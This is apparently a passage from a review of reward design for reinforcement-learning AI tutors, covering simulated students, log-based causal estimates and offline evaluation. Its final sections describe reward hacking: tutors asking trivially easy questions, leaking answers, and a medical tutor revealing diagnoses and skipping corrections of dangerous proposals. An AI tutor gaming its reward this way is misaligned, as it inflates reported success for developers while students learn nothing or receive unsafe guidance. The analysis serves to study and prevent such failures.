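With λ at 0.5, GPT-4o's reply scores about 0.80 and the trained tutor's scores 0.92. The trained tutor scored higher by asking an easier question, which Scarlatos and colleagues found was its main way of raising predicted correctness.

At CK-12 and Khan Academy, the platform sets the next question, but here the tutor writes the question whose answer determines its reward. Suppose a student has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem in one go, and an 80 percent chance on each of three smaller steps. Asking for the steps separately raises the reward per turn from 0.5 to 0.8, but the student's chance of getting all three right is 0.8³, or 51 percent, which is hardly better than the chance of solving the problem in one go.

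Splitting a problem into steps is also ordinary good teaching, and most of the trained tutor's questions were not trivial. One asked how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB per minute, which requires the student to set up the calculation before doing it. But the reward doesn't distinguish steps the student needed from steps she didn't, and it gives no credit for later asking her to put the steps together.

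The team also trained tutors with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. As λ rose, predicted correctness generally went up and the teaching grade generally went down. But raising λ from 0.75 to 1 brought no further gain in predicted correctness, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduced the teaching grade, so training for each goal seemed to help with the other at the ends of the range. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest a value between 0.5 and 0.75 for developers who want both.

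Two university students then ranked replies from the human tutor, GPT-4o and the trained tutor by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. Over 50 tutor turns, the trained tutor had the best average rank, 1.75, against 2.12 and 2.13 for the other two. But the raters hardly agreed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.06 between the two raters and averaged 0.08 between the raters and LLMKT. The paper attributes this to the many near-ties between replies. Either way, these rankings can't confirm that LLMKT ranks replies correctly.

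Real students' next responses would be a better check, but MathDial has no real students. Crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. LLMKT therefore learned to predict how GPT-3.5 answers when simulating a child, and the tutor learned to elicit correct answers from that simulated child. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

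### StudentSim, built on real learners' records

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to build simulated students from the records of real people, but one person leaves few records. In their data on English learners, the median learner had written three essays, far too few to train a model on.

Their solution is to first train one model per subject on the pooled records of many students, so that it learns common mistakes and the usual form of an answer. They then copy this model for each student they want to simulate and continue training the copy on that student's records alone. The base model is Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the records come from an online chess platform, a collection of essays with teachers' corrections, and a set of maths answers.

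Yang and colleagues measure the simulator's fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well it reproduces what the student did without help: the same chess move, the same option in a multiple-choice maths question, or the same rate and kinds of error in an essay. Responsiveness is how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a tutor's guidance.

| | Chess | English writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
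| Students in the pool | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Records in the pool | 100,000 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| Records per individual student | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Fidelity: StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Fidelity: GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness: StudentSim | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The gain in fidelity is large in chess and small in the two school subjects, where there were far fewer records. Chess also has a specialised alternative, Maia2, which predicts human moves from a player's rating. It reached a fidelity of 0.45, but it can't take guidance as input.

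A simulated student with a higher responsiveness score is more teachable but may be less realistic. The score measures how often the student gives the right answer after guidance, with right answers taken from a chess engine's best move in chess and an answer key in maths. Language models wrote the guidance in both subjects, so the players and pupils in the records never saw it, and nobody knows how they would have reacted. A chess score of 0.91 describes a player who finds the engine's best move nine times out of ten after a hint, including hints that only ask questions. Real players would probably do worse. Yang and colleagues chose the right answer as the target because it is what a tutor's training should reward, and they leave the comparison with real reactions to later studies.

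### A chess tutor trained on StudentSim

Yang and colleagues then used the simulator to train a chess tutor. Each training episode starts from a position in which a real player chose a bad move. The tutor writes guidance, the simulator reads it and picks a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish rates both moves. The core of the reward is the improvement:

reward = rating of the new move − rating of the player's original move

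Two small additional scorers could reduce this reward. One checked whether the explanation followed the intended teaching style, and the other checked whether it described the board correctly. Both used the simulator's internal activity as input.

The team compared the trained tutor with the same tutor before reinforcement learning and with a version trained with GPT-5.4 simulating the student. Eight competitive chess players rated the guidance without knowing which tutor had written it.

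| Tutor | Replies with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Experts gave these ratings, and no chess player took lessons from any of the tutors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tutors would improve anyone's chess. But the ratings come from outside the training loop, unlike the 0.65 from LLMKT.

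The comparison also can't show how much the simulated student contributed, because only the StudentSim version had the two extra scorers. Its biggest gains were in factual accuracy and in fit to a student who prefers Socratic questions, which are close to what those scorers measured. The quality of guidance, which had no dedicated scorer, rose by only about a third of a point. Yang and colleagues reply that such scorers need a simulator whose internals are open to inspection, and GPT-5.4's are not. That is a good practical argument for an open simulator, but a separate program could also check whether a knight is on the square the tutor mentions.

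StudentSim used the pooled simulator for the reward, rather than the individual ones, to avoid fitting the tutor to one student's quirks. Modelling each student separately, the most laborious part of the work, therefore did not contribute to the tutor's improvement.

### Simulated students for whole conversations

A tutoring session can run to dozens of messages, unlike a chess move, which takes one step. For TeachLM, Perczel and colleagues trained a version of Gemini on the students' side of their tutoring transcripts. They gave each project an ID during training, and could later reproduce a particular student's manner by giving the model that project's ID and a list of facts about the student. Each time they tested a tutor, they ran ten conversations with each of ten simulated students. They used the student model only for testing, not as a reward.

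A student model trained on real transcripts came closer than a prompted model to matching how much real students write. When real students chatted with a GPT-4 tutor, they wrote about 26 words per message and 10.5 percent of all the words. Gemini, prompted to play the student, wrote 66 words per message and 22 percent of the total. The team chose the version of the trained model partly because its figures matched the real students', so the match is not an independent test. These figures also don't measure whether the model makes students' mistakes or learns at their speed.

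This matters for TeachLM's main result, that its tutor doubled the student's share of the talking. The student in question was this model.

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated student in training and tried to make it controllable. Their program first breaks a maths problem into the pieces of knowledge it requires and records which pieces depend on which. Each simulated student has only some of these pieces, and has a profile of five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. The program picks an intention for each student message, such as attempting an answer or asking for help, and then writes the message to fit. After each exchange, it updates its record of what the student has mastered.

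An LLM judge provides the reward by reading the whole conversation and scoring the tutor on eight aspects of teaching. The score doesn't include a test of the simulated student on a new problem. The student serves as the tutor's conversation partner, so an unrealistic student distorts the reward less directly here than in StudentSim, but it still determines which situations the tutor practises on.

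The simulated student may also determine how long a lesson lasts. Reinforcement learning raised the judge's average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but conversations grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. A real child would often have left by then. The team added a penalty for long conversations, which brought them back to 6.9 rounds and raised the final score to 92.9.

*PEARL* checks its simulator in several ways. Experts read single messages and judged whether a real student on Eedi, a maths learning platform, had written them. They were right 61.8 percent of the time for this simulator, compared with 63.3 and 65.3 percent for two older ones. A score of 50 percent would mean they couldn't tell. The trained tutor also scored 11 to 15 points higher than the untrained one with each of the three simulators, so it had not just learned the quirks of one. But all three are language models playing students, and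 comparing results across them can't expose a fault they share.

Experienced teachers who compared full conversations preferred the trained tutor to its untrained version in about 66 percent of cases, counting ties as half. But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor, although neither had this training.

### A student who accepts any correction

Simulators do seem to share the fault of being too easy to correct. A child might work out 82 − 25 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column and get 63. A tutor who explains borrowing addresses that mistake. A tutor who explains something else about subtraction shouldn't change the child's mind, and one who says only "try again" probably won't help much.

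Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven language models a wrong answer of this kind, told them to play the student, and tried all three sorts of feedback. On a set of arithmetic problems, two of the models switched to the correct answer this often:

| The tutor's feedback | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| addresses the real mistake | 96% | 73% |
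| addresses a different mistake | 94% | 68% |
| says only that the answer is wrong | 93% | 59% |

A selective flip score summarises this as the first rate minus the average of the other two. It was 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.09 for Llama. Any criticism seems to prompt the models to solve the problem properly. Asking them to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference, and neither did having them explain the wrong answer first. Stronger models could explain the misconception convincingly, then drop it at the next message.

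Real students sometimes correct themselves without help. On CK-12's question about membrane proteins, 31 percent of those who simply tried again were right. So a realistic score would be below 1, but correction rates above 90 percent after being told only "wrong" are hard to believe.

A tutor trained on such a student learns almost nothing about diagnosing mistakes. Suppose real students reach the right answer 60 percent of the time when the tutor addresses their actual mistake and 20 percent when it addresses the wrong one. The tutor starts out doing each half the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. Training to the optimum on real students multiplies the odds of the better reply by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, so the tutor ends up addressing the right mistake 98 percent of the time. With GPT-OSS-120B as the student, the difference in reward is only 0.02,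 so the odds go up by a factor of 1.22 and the tutor addresses the right mistake 55 percent of the time. Its average reward still looks excellent, at about 0.95.

Training the tutor on Llama's responses would have a worse effect. Llama switched more often after feedback on the wrong mistake than after a plain "wrong", apparently because the feedback was specific. Under the same assumptions, a tutor that initially gave those two replies equally often would end up explaining the wrong mistake 71 percent of the time, which would give a real child a second thing to be confused about.

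Do and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the simulator to change its answer only when the feedback fits. This raised a small Qwen model's selective flip score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on questions from Eedi, but raised Llama's score on the Eedi questions by only 0.09. GPT-4o-mini wrote the example reactions for this training, so the simulator follows the researchers' idea of a stubborn student and hasn't learned from real students.

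StudentSim's responsiveness test would not catch this fault, because all the guidance in the test points to the right answer. A simulated student that follows any hint, right or wrong, can therefore score as well as one that understands the hint.

### How closely simulated students match real ones

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested simulated students on about 1,900 chats between Eedi's human tutors and middle-school students. They had models write the student's next message and compared it with what the student actually wrote.

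| How often the message matched | GPT-4.1 with a prompt | Small model trained on real chats | GPT-4.1 with a summary of that very chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message (an answer, a question, small talk) | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Right or wrong, as the student was | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Same mistake, where the student made one | 2% | 5% | 19% |

The prompted model matched students' right and wrong answers about as well as the trained one, mainly because both it and the students usually answered correctly. It almost never made the student's actual mistake, even though mistakes are what a tutor most needs to practise on. Even when the prompt revealed how the student had behaved in that conversation, four out of five mistakes did not match.

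A low match is partly due to chance, since the same child might make a different mistake tomorrow, and nobody knows how well a perfect simulator would do on this test. A simulator may only need to produce the right mix of mistakes across many students to be useful for training a tutor. The trained model came closer to the real mix of messages, but it wrote in much the same way for every student, while some real students were curt, some were wordy, and some sounded helpless throughout.

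Teachers have noticed other differences. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) cites a study by Martynova and colleagues in which simulated students rarely showed frustration, stayed unnaturally attentive and accepted feedback without resistance. A tutor trained on them gets little practice with children who are bored or annoyed. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a "competence paradox", in which a model that can solve the problem has to act like someone who can't. This fits Do and colleagues' finding that models that were better at solving the problems attended less to which mistake the tutor had addressed. Newer and stronger models may therefore be worse at simulating students unless developers train them to do it.

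Adak and colleagues separate three things that a simulator can get right: how students behave, how much they know, and how they change after different replies from the tutor. A reward depends most on the third, which has the least evidence. *PEARL* and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compared single simulated messages with real ones, TeachLM compared amounts of talk, and StudentSim compared unaided answers. Do and colleagues varied the tutor's reply but had no real students to compare with. Platforms that have randomly assigned hints, as CK-12 did, have the data to make that comparison for short hints. Making it for long conversations would require trying different tutors on real students, which simulators are meant to make unnecessary.

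*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* recommends such a trial before any tool built this way is widely used. It also warns that simulators may be biased towards the groups best represented in the training data. A tutor trained on these simulators could then work worst for the children whose records were missing, and a test on the same simulated students would not show it.

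## What interaction logs can show about cause and effect

Logs of real students avoid the flaws of simulated students, and large platforms already have millions of these logs. But a log records only what a student did after the reply she got, not what she would have done after a different one. A reward is supposed to reflect the difference between the two.

### Why good explanations can look harmful

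Suppose a tutor either gives a hint or explains the whole solution, and the reward is 1 if the student gets the next question right. Half of the tutor's 1,000 students are struggling. The tutor explains the whole solution to 80 percent of the struggling students and 20 percent of the others.

| Next question right | Full explanation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling students | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
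| Other students | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Everyone in the logs | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Everyone, if a coin toss picks the reply | 325 of 500 (65%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |

Explanations raise the success rate by ten points for both struggling students and the others. In the logs as a whole, they seem to lower it by 20 points because most of the students who got them were struggling. A developer who rewarded each kind of reply by its average result would train the tutor to stop explaining. If a coin toss decides which kind of reply each student gets, each kind goes to 250 struggling students and 250 others, and the averages show the ten-point advantage.

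Good tutoring makes this error worse. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that effective human tutors give more specific help after a failure and less after a success. Logs of their sessions will therefore tend to show the most specific help alongside the worst results.

A reward model that takes the conversation as input can correct part of the error by comparing replies to students who seem equally stuck. This is easier with AI tutors because a log of the model's full input includes everything about the student that influenced the choice of reply. The log still doesn't capture all the reasons for students' own choices, such as when to ask for help.

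Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, studied Eedi, where students can open a chat with a human tutor at any point. Students tend to do so when they are least likely to succeed alone, so simple comparisons often make tutoring look harmful. The team compared 5,163 tutored problems with 91,449 attempts at the same problems by students who never used the tutors. They used a knowledge-tracing model to estimate what each student knew at that moment and compared students in similar positions. By this comparison, tutoring raised the chance of getting the next problem right by about 4 percentage points, and the first problem on the next skill by about 3.

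The estimate assumes that nothing missing from the data affects both the request for help and the next answer. For example, two students with the same record may differ in how much they want to understand today's problem. The estimate stayed about the same when the team added schools, test scores and family background, which is reassuring. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, that its logs can be used to test whether a tutor's style predicts students' results but not whether it causes them.

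Randomising which students get help when they ask would mean refusing some who are struggling, which Vanacore and colleagues consider ethically prohibitive in many cases. A chatbot's operator can instead randomise which of two reasonable replies a student receives, much as CK-12 did with its aids.

### Who is in the data

Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of missing results. Even in Berkeley's CS61A course, students rated only about 38 percent of the tutor's comments. Suppose 100 students get the same reply. Fifty feel confident, and 60 percent of those rate it, with 80 percent of the ratings positive. The other 50 are confused, and only 10 percent of those rate it, with 20 percent of the ratings positive. The developer sees 25 thumbs-up in 35 ratings, or 71 percent. If the rest of each group had rated the reply the same way, the share would have been 50 percent.

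A developer who knew how often each group rates could weight the ratings to compensate:

24 / 0.6 + 1 / 0.1 = 50 thumbs-up from 100 students

This assumes that the lost students who rate have the same opinion as those who don't. It also makes one student's rating count for ten people, so one accidental thumbs-up would move the result by ten points.

Students who quit create a similar gap. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) analysed four sets of practice logs. They point out that records of a twentieth exercise come only from students who got that far, who may be more motivated or more able than the rest. They reweighted the records to keep the mix of estimated ability constant, but this can't correct for motivation, which the logs don't record. A reply that tutors mostly give late in a session, such as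 "try one without me", could therefore earn a high reward because the students still there are more motivated.

The mix of students also changes with the calendar, which is probably why Udeshi and colleagues saw Khan Academy's results improve in the holidays, when practice is voluntary. Suppose motivated students get 80 percent of next items right and the others get 60 percent. If motivated students make up 30 percent of users in term and 70 percent in the holidays, the average rises from 66 to 74 percent with no change to the tutor. That 8-point rise is more than twice the largest gain Khan Academy reported from a single experiment.

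Even a side-by-side test in December shows only which tutor is better for December's students. They may be happy to work through a long series of questions that January's students would abandon.

A changing mix of students can also disrupt training. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) trained a tutor on live sessions with children aged about 9 to 12 who were learning about volume. The tutor chose between a direct hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement and a smiley, and the algorithm updated it after every ten children. The reward was mainly how much a child's score improved from a test before the lesson to one after it. A batch of children who already knew the material had little room to improve, so the tutor earned a low reward whatever it did. The team kept adding new sources of recruits, and scores on the first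 test varied considerably over time. The tutor's performance had not settled after 28 updates, and the researchers think this variation was probably the main reason.

### Which turn deserves the credit

A test at the end of a session gives one number for the whole conversation. *HOPE* (2023) uses logs from 1,307 students, who all worked through the same ten problems with a tutoring program. The only reward is each student's learning gain, which is available after the last problem.

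Suppose a session has 20 tutor turns, and a well-chosen question at turn seven adds one point to a test marked out of 100. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, the sample-size formula used for CK-12's aids gives 15.7 × 15² / 1², so evaluating that one question at that one point in one lesson would take about 3,500 students with the question and 3,500 without it.

Rewarding each turn by the student's next message needs far less data but favours short-sighted replies. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to pass credit back from later turns, which is to estimate a value for each move:

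Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the state of the conversation, a is the tutor's move, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is a possible next move. γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. If a state usually leads to a correct answer, the moves that lead to that state get some of the credit.

The method needs states that recur, and whole conversations almost never do. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) therefore reduced each conversation to 25 numbers, such as whether the student had just asked a question or sounded positive. A small policy used these numbers to choose one of four moves: instruct, encourage, refocus the student, or ask a question. A language model then wrote the reply. The reward was +1 if the student solved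 the problem within 20 turns and −1 otherwise.

The team trained the policy on 3,000 artificial dialogues about one problem on average speed, then on 2,500 more in which the tutor tried moves with a higher estimated value. In 300 conversations with a simulated student, the final tutor got the student to the solution more often than a tutor that had only a prompt, but on seven new problems its advantage was too small to be significant.

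However, a policy trained to imitate the original tutor's moves from the compact state's 25 numbers did worse than the original tutor, probably because two different conversations could produce the same numbers. A short description of the student makes credit easier to assign, but it may omit details the tutor needs to choose the right reply.

### Testing a new tutor on old conversations

Offline evaluation uses old logs to estimate how a new tutor would have performed, without giving it to students. Khan Academy replays stored conversations before its live tests, but this method can check only single replies, because the student's next message in the log was a response to the old tutor.

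Importance weighting avoids having to guess what the student would have written. It gives more weight to logged conversations that the new tutor would have been more likely to produce, and less to the others:

V = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Rᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | xₜ) / p(aₜ | xₜ)

V is the estimated average reward of the new tutor, and n is the number of logged conversations. Rᵢ is the reward of conversation i, and wᵢ is its weight. The symbol Π means the product of the ratios for all turns t. Each ratio is the probability of the logged reply aₜ under the new tutor, π, divided by its probability under the old one, p, given the conversation so far, xₜ.

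In the example with hints, suppose the new tutor always explains. The old tutor explained to struggling students with probability 0.8, so their conversations with explanations get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. For the other students, the weight is 1/0.2 = 5. Conversations with hints get a weight of zero. The estimate is (160 × 1.25 + 90 × 5) / 1,000, or 65 percent, the same as the coin-toss result, even though the logs are misleading.

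It could do so because the old tutor sometimes explained to both groups, with known probabilities. If the old tutor had never explained to the stronger students, no weighting could make up for the missing cases.

Long dialogues cause a different failure because few of them match the new tutor's choices at every turn. Suppose the old tutor chose between a hint and a question with equal probability at each of ten turns, and the new tutor would always ask a question. Each matching turn has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, so a dialogue that matches throughout gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Every other dialogue gets a weight of zero. Only about ten of 10,000 logged dialogues will count. If ten matching dialogues end in success, the estimated success rate is 10 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 102 percent. With 20 turns, about one dialogue in a million would match.

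A single chatbot reply can cause this problem, because modest changes in the probability of each word can combine to make a 30-word reply 1,000 times as likely. Restricting the tutor to a few labelled moves or changing it only slightly helps.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards, but it doesn't add matching dialogues. The two versions can also give different estimates. Girard and colleagues tried both on nearly three million answers from Pix, a platform for digital skills. For a policy with a reference value of 1.98, the first gave 1.78 and the second 2.17.

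Girard and colleagues avoided the long products by treating each exercise as a separate decision, with a higher reward for correct answers to harder exercises. They estimated that new ways of choosing the difficulty would raise this reward by up to 39 percent, but the reward measures immediate success, not lasting learning. They recommend that platforms deliberately vary what they give students and publish how they choose it. For a chatbot, this would mean storing the probability of each choice as well as the reply.

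### A 58 percent gain that wasn't there

When the weights become unusable, developers can train a model to predict the rewards of a new policy. The model will produce a prediction for any move, even one that rarely appears in its training data.

Bora ran into this problem in a 2026 Stanford course project, *Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The project used 503 logged sessions from a language-tutoring product, with about 20 tutor turns each. The reward depended mainly on whether the student replied and how long the reply was. Policies chose among eight moves, and a model trained on the logs estimated their value.

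| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Human tutors in the logs | 26.55 (measured) |
| Imitation of the human tutors | 24.30 |
| Always ask a follow-up question | 26.17 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.97 |

Nam and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that penalises moves that are rare in the data. The resulting policy appeared to beat the human tutors by 58 percent, yet it differed from them in only about 11 percent of its moves. Bora concluded that the gain was an error in the evaluation. The policy picks the moves with the highest estimated values, which tend to be overestimates.

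One of Bora's arguments for doubting the policy's estimated value is weaker than the project suggests. The estimate fell when the policy's choices became more random, but that would also happen to a policy that really was better. The reward scale gives a better reason for doubt. The maximum for a 20-turn session is about 45.5, which requires the student to write at least 30 words in every reply. A value of 42 would be close to that maximum, but students' replies averaged nine words after they were given an example, the move this policy favoured more than the humans did.

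This is one student's coursework on one type of lesson. Moves were labelled by keywords, and there was no live test. But the error the coursework describes is a known weakness of the method, and a developer who looked only at the highest score would have released the wrong tutor.

### When reinforcement learning beat simpler teaching

Some policies learned from student data have done well with real students. In *Where's the Reward?* (2019), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed 41 experiments on using reinforcement learning to choose what students do next. In 21 of them, a learned policy significantly outperformed every alternative tested.

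How well learned policies worked depended on the task. They did better than the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies of paired facts, such as foreign words and their translations, where psychologists already had good models of forgetting. When the policies chose between types of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve, they did better in 4 of 10 studies and helped only weaker students in another 4. When they had to order topics that build on each other, no study found a clear advantage over all the alternatives.

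The comparison policies were often weak too. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit for all students or for weaker students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random choice or with other policies not known to be good. About a third of the studies without such a benefit used only these comparisons. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found that the learned policy was clearly better overall.

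Logs misled the reviewers when they designed a policy for their own fractions tutor. The policy gave the quickest problems first and skipped skills the student had probably mastered. Most of their models, fitted to earlier logs, predicted a gain of at least one point on a 16-point test. In an experiment with 220 students, the new policy's group scored 7.97 and the comparison group scored 8.12. In the old logs, students had usually reached the quick problems after a lot of practice, but students who got them first took much longer.

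All these studies predate tutors built on large language models. A tutor that writes its own replies has many more options than a program choosing between an example and a problem, and the topics it teaches often build on each other. The review therefore gives more support to training such a tutor to make a few well-understood choices than to training it to choose every word.

### Students whom the average hides

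Even a perfectly measured average effect can hide harm to some students. Suppose a new tutoring style raises success by 4 percentage points for 900 students and lowers it by 20 for the other 100. The average rises by 1.6 points, so training favours the new style. If nothing in the conversation identifies the smaller group, the tutor will use the new style with them too.

A developer could compare the groups separately, but the smaller one provides little data. With 100 of its members on each version, a 20-point loss would probably show up, but a 10-point loss would usually look like chance. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that many teaching policies are based on fewer than 3,000 logs, and that learned policies can work poorly for students in situations the data seldom covers.

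Some evidence suggests that effects differ between students, mostly in favour of weaker ones. On Eedi, human tutoring helped students more when they had less prior knowledge, though this pattern was slightly weaker among those from low-income families. The estimated effect of individual sessions ranged from about −21 to +20 percentage points, although some of that spread is probably estimation error. In *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, Shen (2019) found that a learned policy helped one type of student, while the others learned equally well with random choices.

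Ruan and colleagues' result is more tentative. Their tutor produced no significant average gain over a version without a story or an AI guide. Children with the lowest starting scores improved by about two points out of eight in both studies, and seemed to benefit more than similar children in the comparison group. In the second study, only seven such children used the tutor, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The story may also have contributed to any benefit.

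Students can respond differently to the same reply without needing different replies, and CK-12 found few cases where personalising its aids helped. The student's situation may matter more than the type of student. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) found that, in real programming chats, how engaged the student's next message was differed only slightly between reply styles overall, but differed more when students were confused, debugging or asking for code. A reward averaged over all these situations would miss most of those larger differences.

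Developers can check for harm to a group of students only if they know who is in it. If they don't record which students are learning in a second language, they can't tell whether a new tutor is harder for those students to follow than the old one. Collecting that information, however, means holding more sensitive data about children.

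## How tutors and students game the signal

Careful analysis of logs can show which replies raise a reward, but the reward may stop reflecting learning once a tutor is trained to maximize it. The tutor can learn to earn the reward without teaching, and students can find ways to get answers without thinking. Students' tricks also end up in the logs used to train the next tutor.

### Easier questions, higher scores

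Reward hacking doesn't require the tutor to plan anything. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable, and several kinds of reply can score well without teaching much:

- revealing the answer, if the reward counts the student's second try
- asking an easier question, if the reward counts right answers to the tutor's own questions
- praising the student, if the reward includes ratings
- ending the dialogue while the student is ahead, if the reward is the share of right answers

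A tutor rewarded for the share of questions a student answers correctly can earn a higher reward by ending the session before a hard question. If a student has answered all three questions correctly so far and has a 60 percent chance of getting a harder fourth one right, asking it lowers her expected share of right answers from 100 to 90 percent.

Asking easier questions is more difficult to recognise as a trick, because good teachers do it too. The tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on predicted answers raised its score mostly this way. In an invented example, a tutor helps students who failed to work out the change from £10 after buying 12 pencils, which come in packs of three for £2. Training rewards the tutor each time a student answers one of its questions correctly.

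| Stage of training | What the tutor asks | Right answers | Students who solve a similar problem alone the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "How could you find the cost of 12 pencils?" | 50% | 40% |
| Middle | "How many packs is that?", "What do they cost?", "What is the change?" | 75% | 40% |
| End | "What is 12 ÷ 3?", "What is 4 × 2?", "What is 10 − 8?" | 95% | 40% |

By the end, students are practising arithmetic they could already do. The tutor has decided when to divide, multiply and subtract, but students will have to make those decisions themselves in the next day's problem. If the reward adds up right answers instead of averaging them, it rises from 0.5 to 2.85 per student, which makes the lesson look excellent in the log, and a fourth trivial question would raise it further.

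Where the platform sets the questions, as at CK-12 and Khan Academy, a tutor can still give away the answer.

### A medical tutor that revealed the diagnosis

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor trained to lead simulated ward rounds, where a group of medical students works towards a diagnosis. In early experiments, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early when the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct one. With a reward that emphasised friendliness, it sometimes softened or skipped its correction when a student proposed something dangerous, much as chatbots trained on ratings learn to flatter. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

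A mixed reward replaced the earlier ones. An LLM judge scores each reply on its structure and Socratic questioning, its analysis of the students, and its clinical accuracy and safety. A reply that reveals the diagnosis now loses points for teaching, even when the diagnosis is right.

If a mixed reward simply adds up the scores, high marks for teaching can still make up for a dangerous error. He et al. therefore added a veto. A reply that fails on factual accuracy, safety or required format gets −15, however good the rest of it is.

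When the team trained a version without the veto, its safety rating fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases and from 8.53 to 7.15 on another. Its teaching rating on the first set hardly changed, from 8.33 to 8.30, so a developer who tracked only teaching quality would have missed the drop in safety.

The veto works only for failures that the judge detects. It applied to 8 to 12 percent of replies early in training and to fewer than 2 percent later. He et al. conclude that the tutor learned the safety limits. The rate would also fall if the tutor learned which unsafe replies the judge misses, so the decline is weak evidence by itself. As a more independent check, three experts in medical education rated the finished tutor 8.57 for safety, about level with OpenAI's o3 at 8.52, but they didn't rate the version without the veto.

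Vetoes suit errors that good teaching can't make up for. In school maths, many faults are matters of degree, such as a hint that gives away slightly too much, and a designer has to decide how much each should lower the reward.

### A price on leaked answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured what happens as that cost changes. They trained a small tutor in conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem eight times with the tutor's words still in view. The reward was

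r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

Here r_sol is the share of the eight attempts that were correct. r_ped is 1 if all the LLM judges accept the whole conversation and 0 if any of them rejects it, for leaking the solution or for faults such as overlong messages. The reward is r_sol for an accepted conversation and r_sol − λ for a rejected one, where λ is the penalty.

Suppose the student succeeds 40 percent of the time after good guidance and 95 percent of the time after being told the answer. If the penalty λ for telling is 0.5 and the judge detects every leak, the tutor's average reward is 0.45 for telling and 0.40 for guiding, so the tutor still does better by telling. Raising λ to 0.75 lowers the reward for telling to 0.20. But if the judge detects only two thirds of the leaks, the average penalty falls to 0.5 and telling again earns a higher reward than guiding.

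The team trained tutors with different penalties and used a judge from another model family to count leaks in the final test.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate, in points | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
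| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the leaks. A penalty of λ = 0.5 eliminated most of them and reduced the gain in solve rate by only about five points. Above 0.5, the trend is uneven. The tutor with λ = 1 leaked more than the one with λ = 0.75, and the one with λ = 1.25 helped the student solve more problems than either.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. But a student who copies a leaked answer counts as successful, so success may fall partly because the student copies less. The experiment involved no real students. It also had no test on a new problem, so it can't show whether a higher penalty reduced the student's learning.

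They also tried making acceptance a hard requirement, so that a rejected conversation received a reward of −λ whatever the student did afterwards. With λ at 1, leaks fell to 5.3 percent, but the solve rate rose by only 12.6 points, about as much as with the untrained tutor. When the tutor could write hidden notes before each reply, the solve rate rose by 20.5 points and leaks were 6.9 percent.

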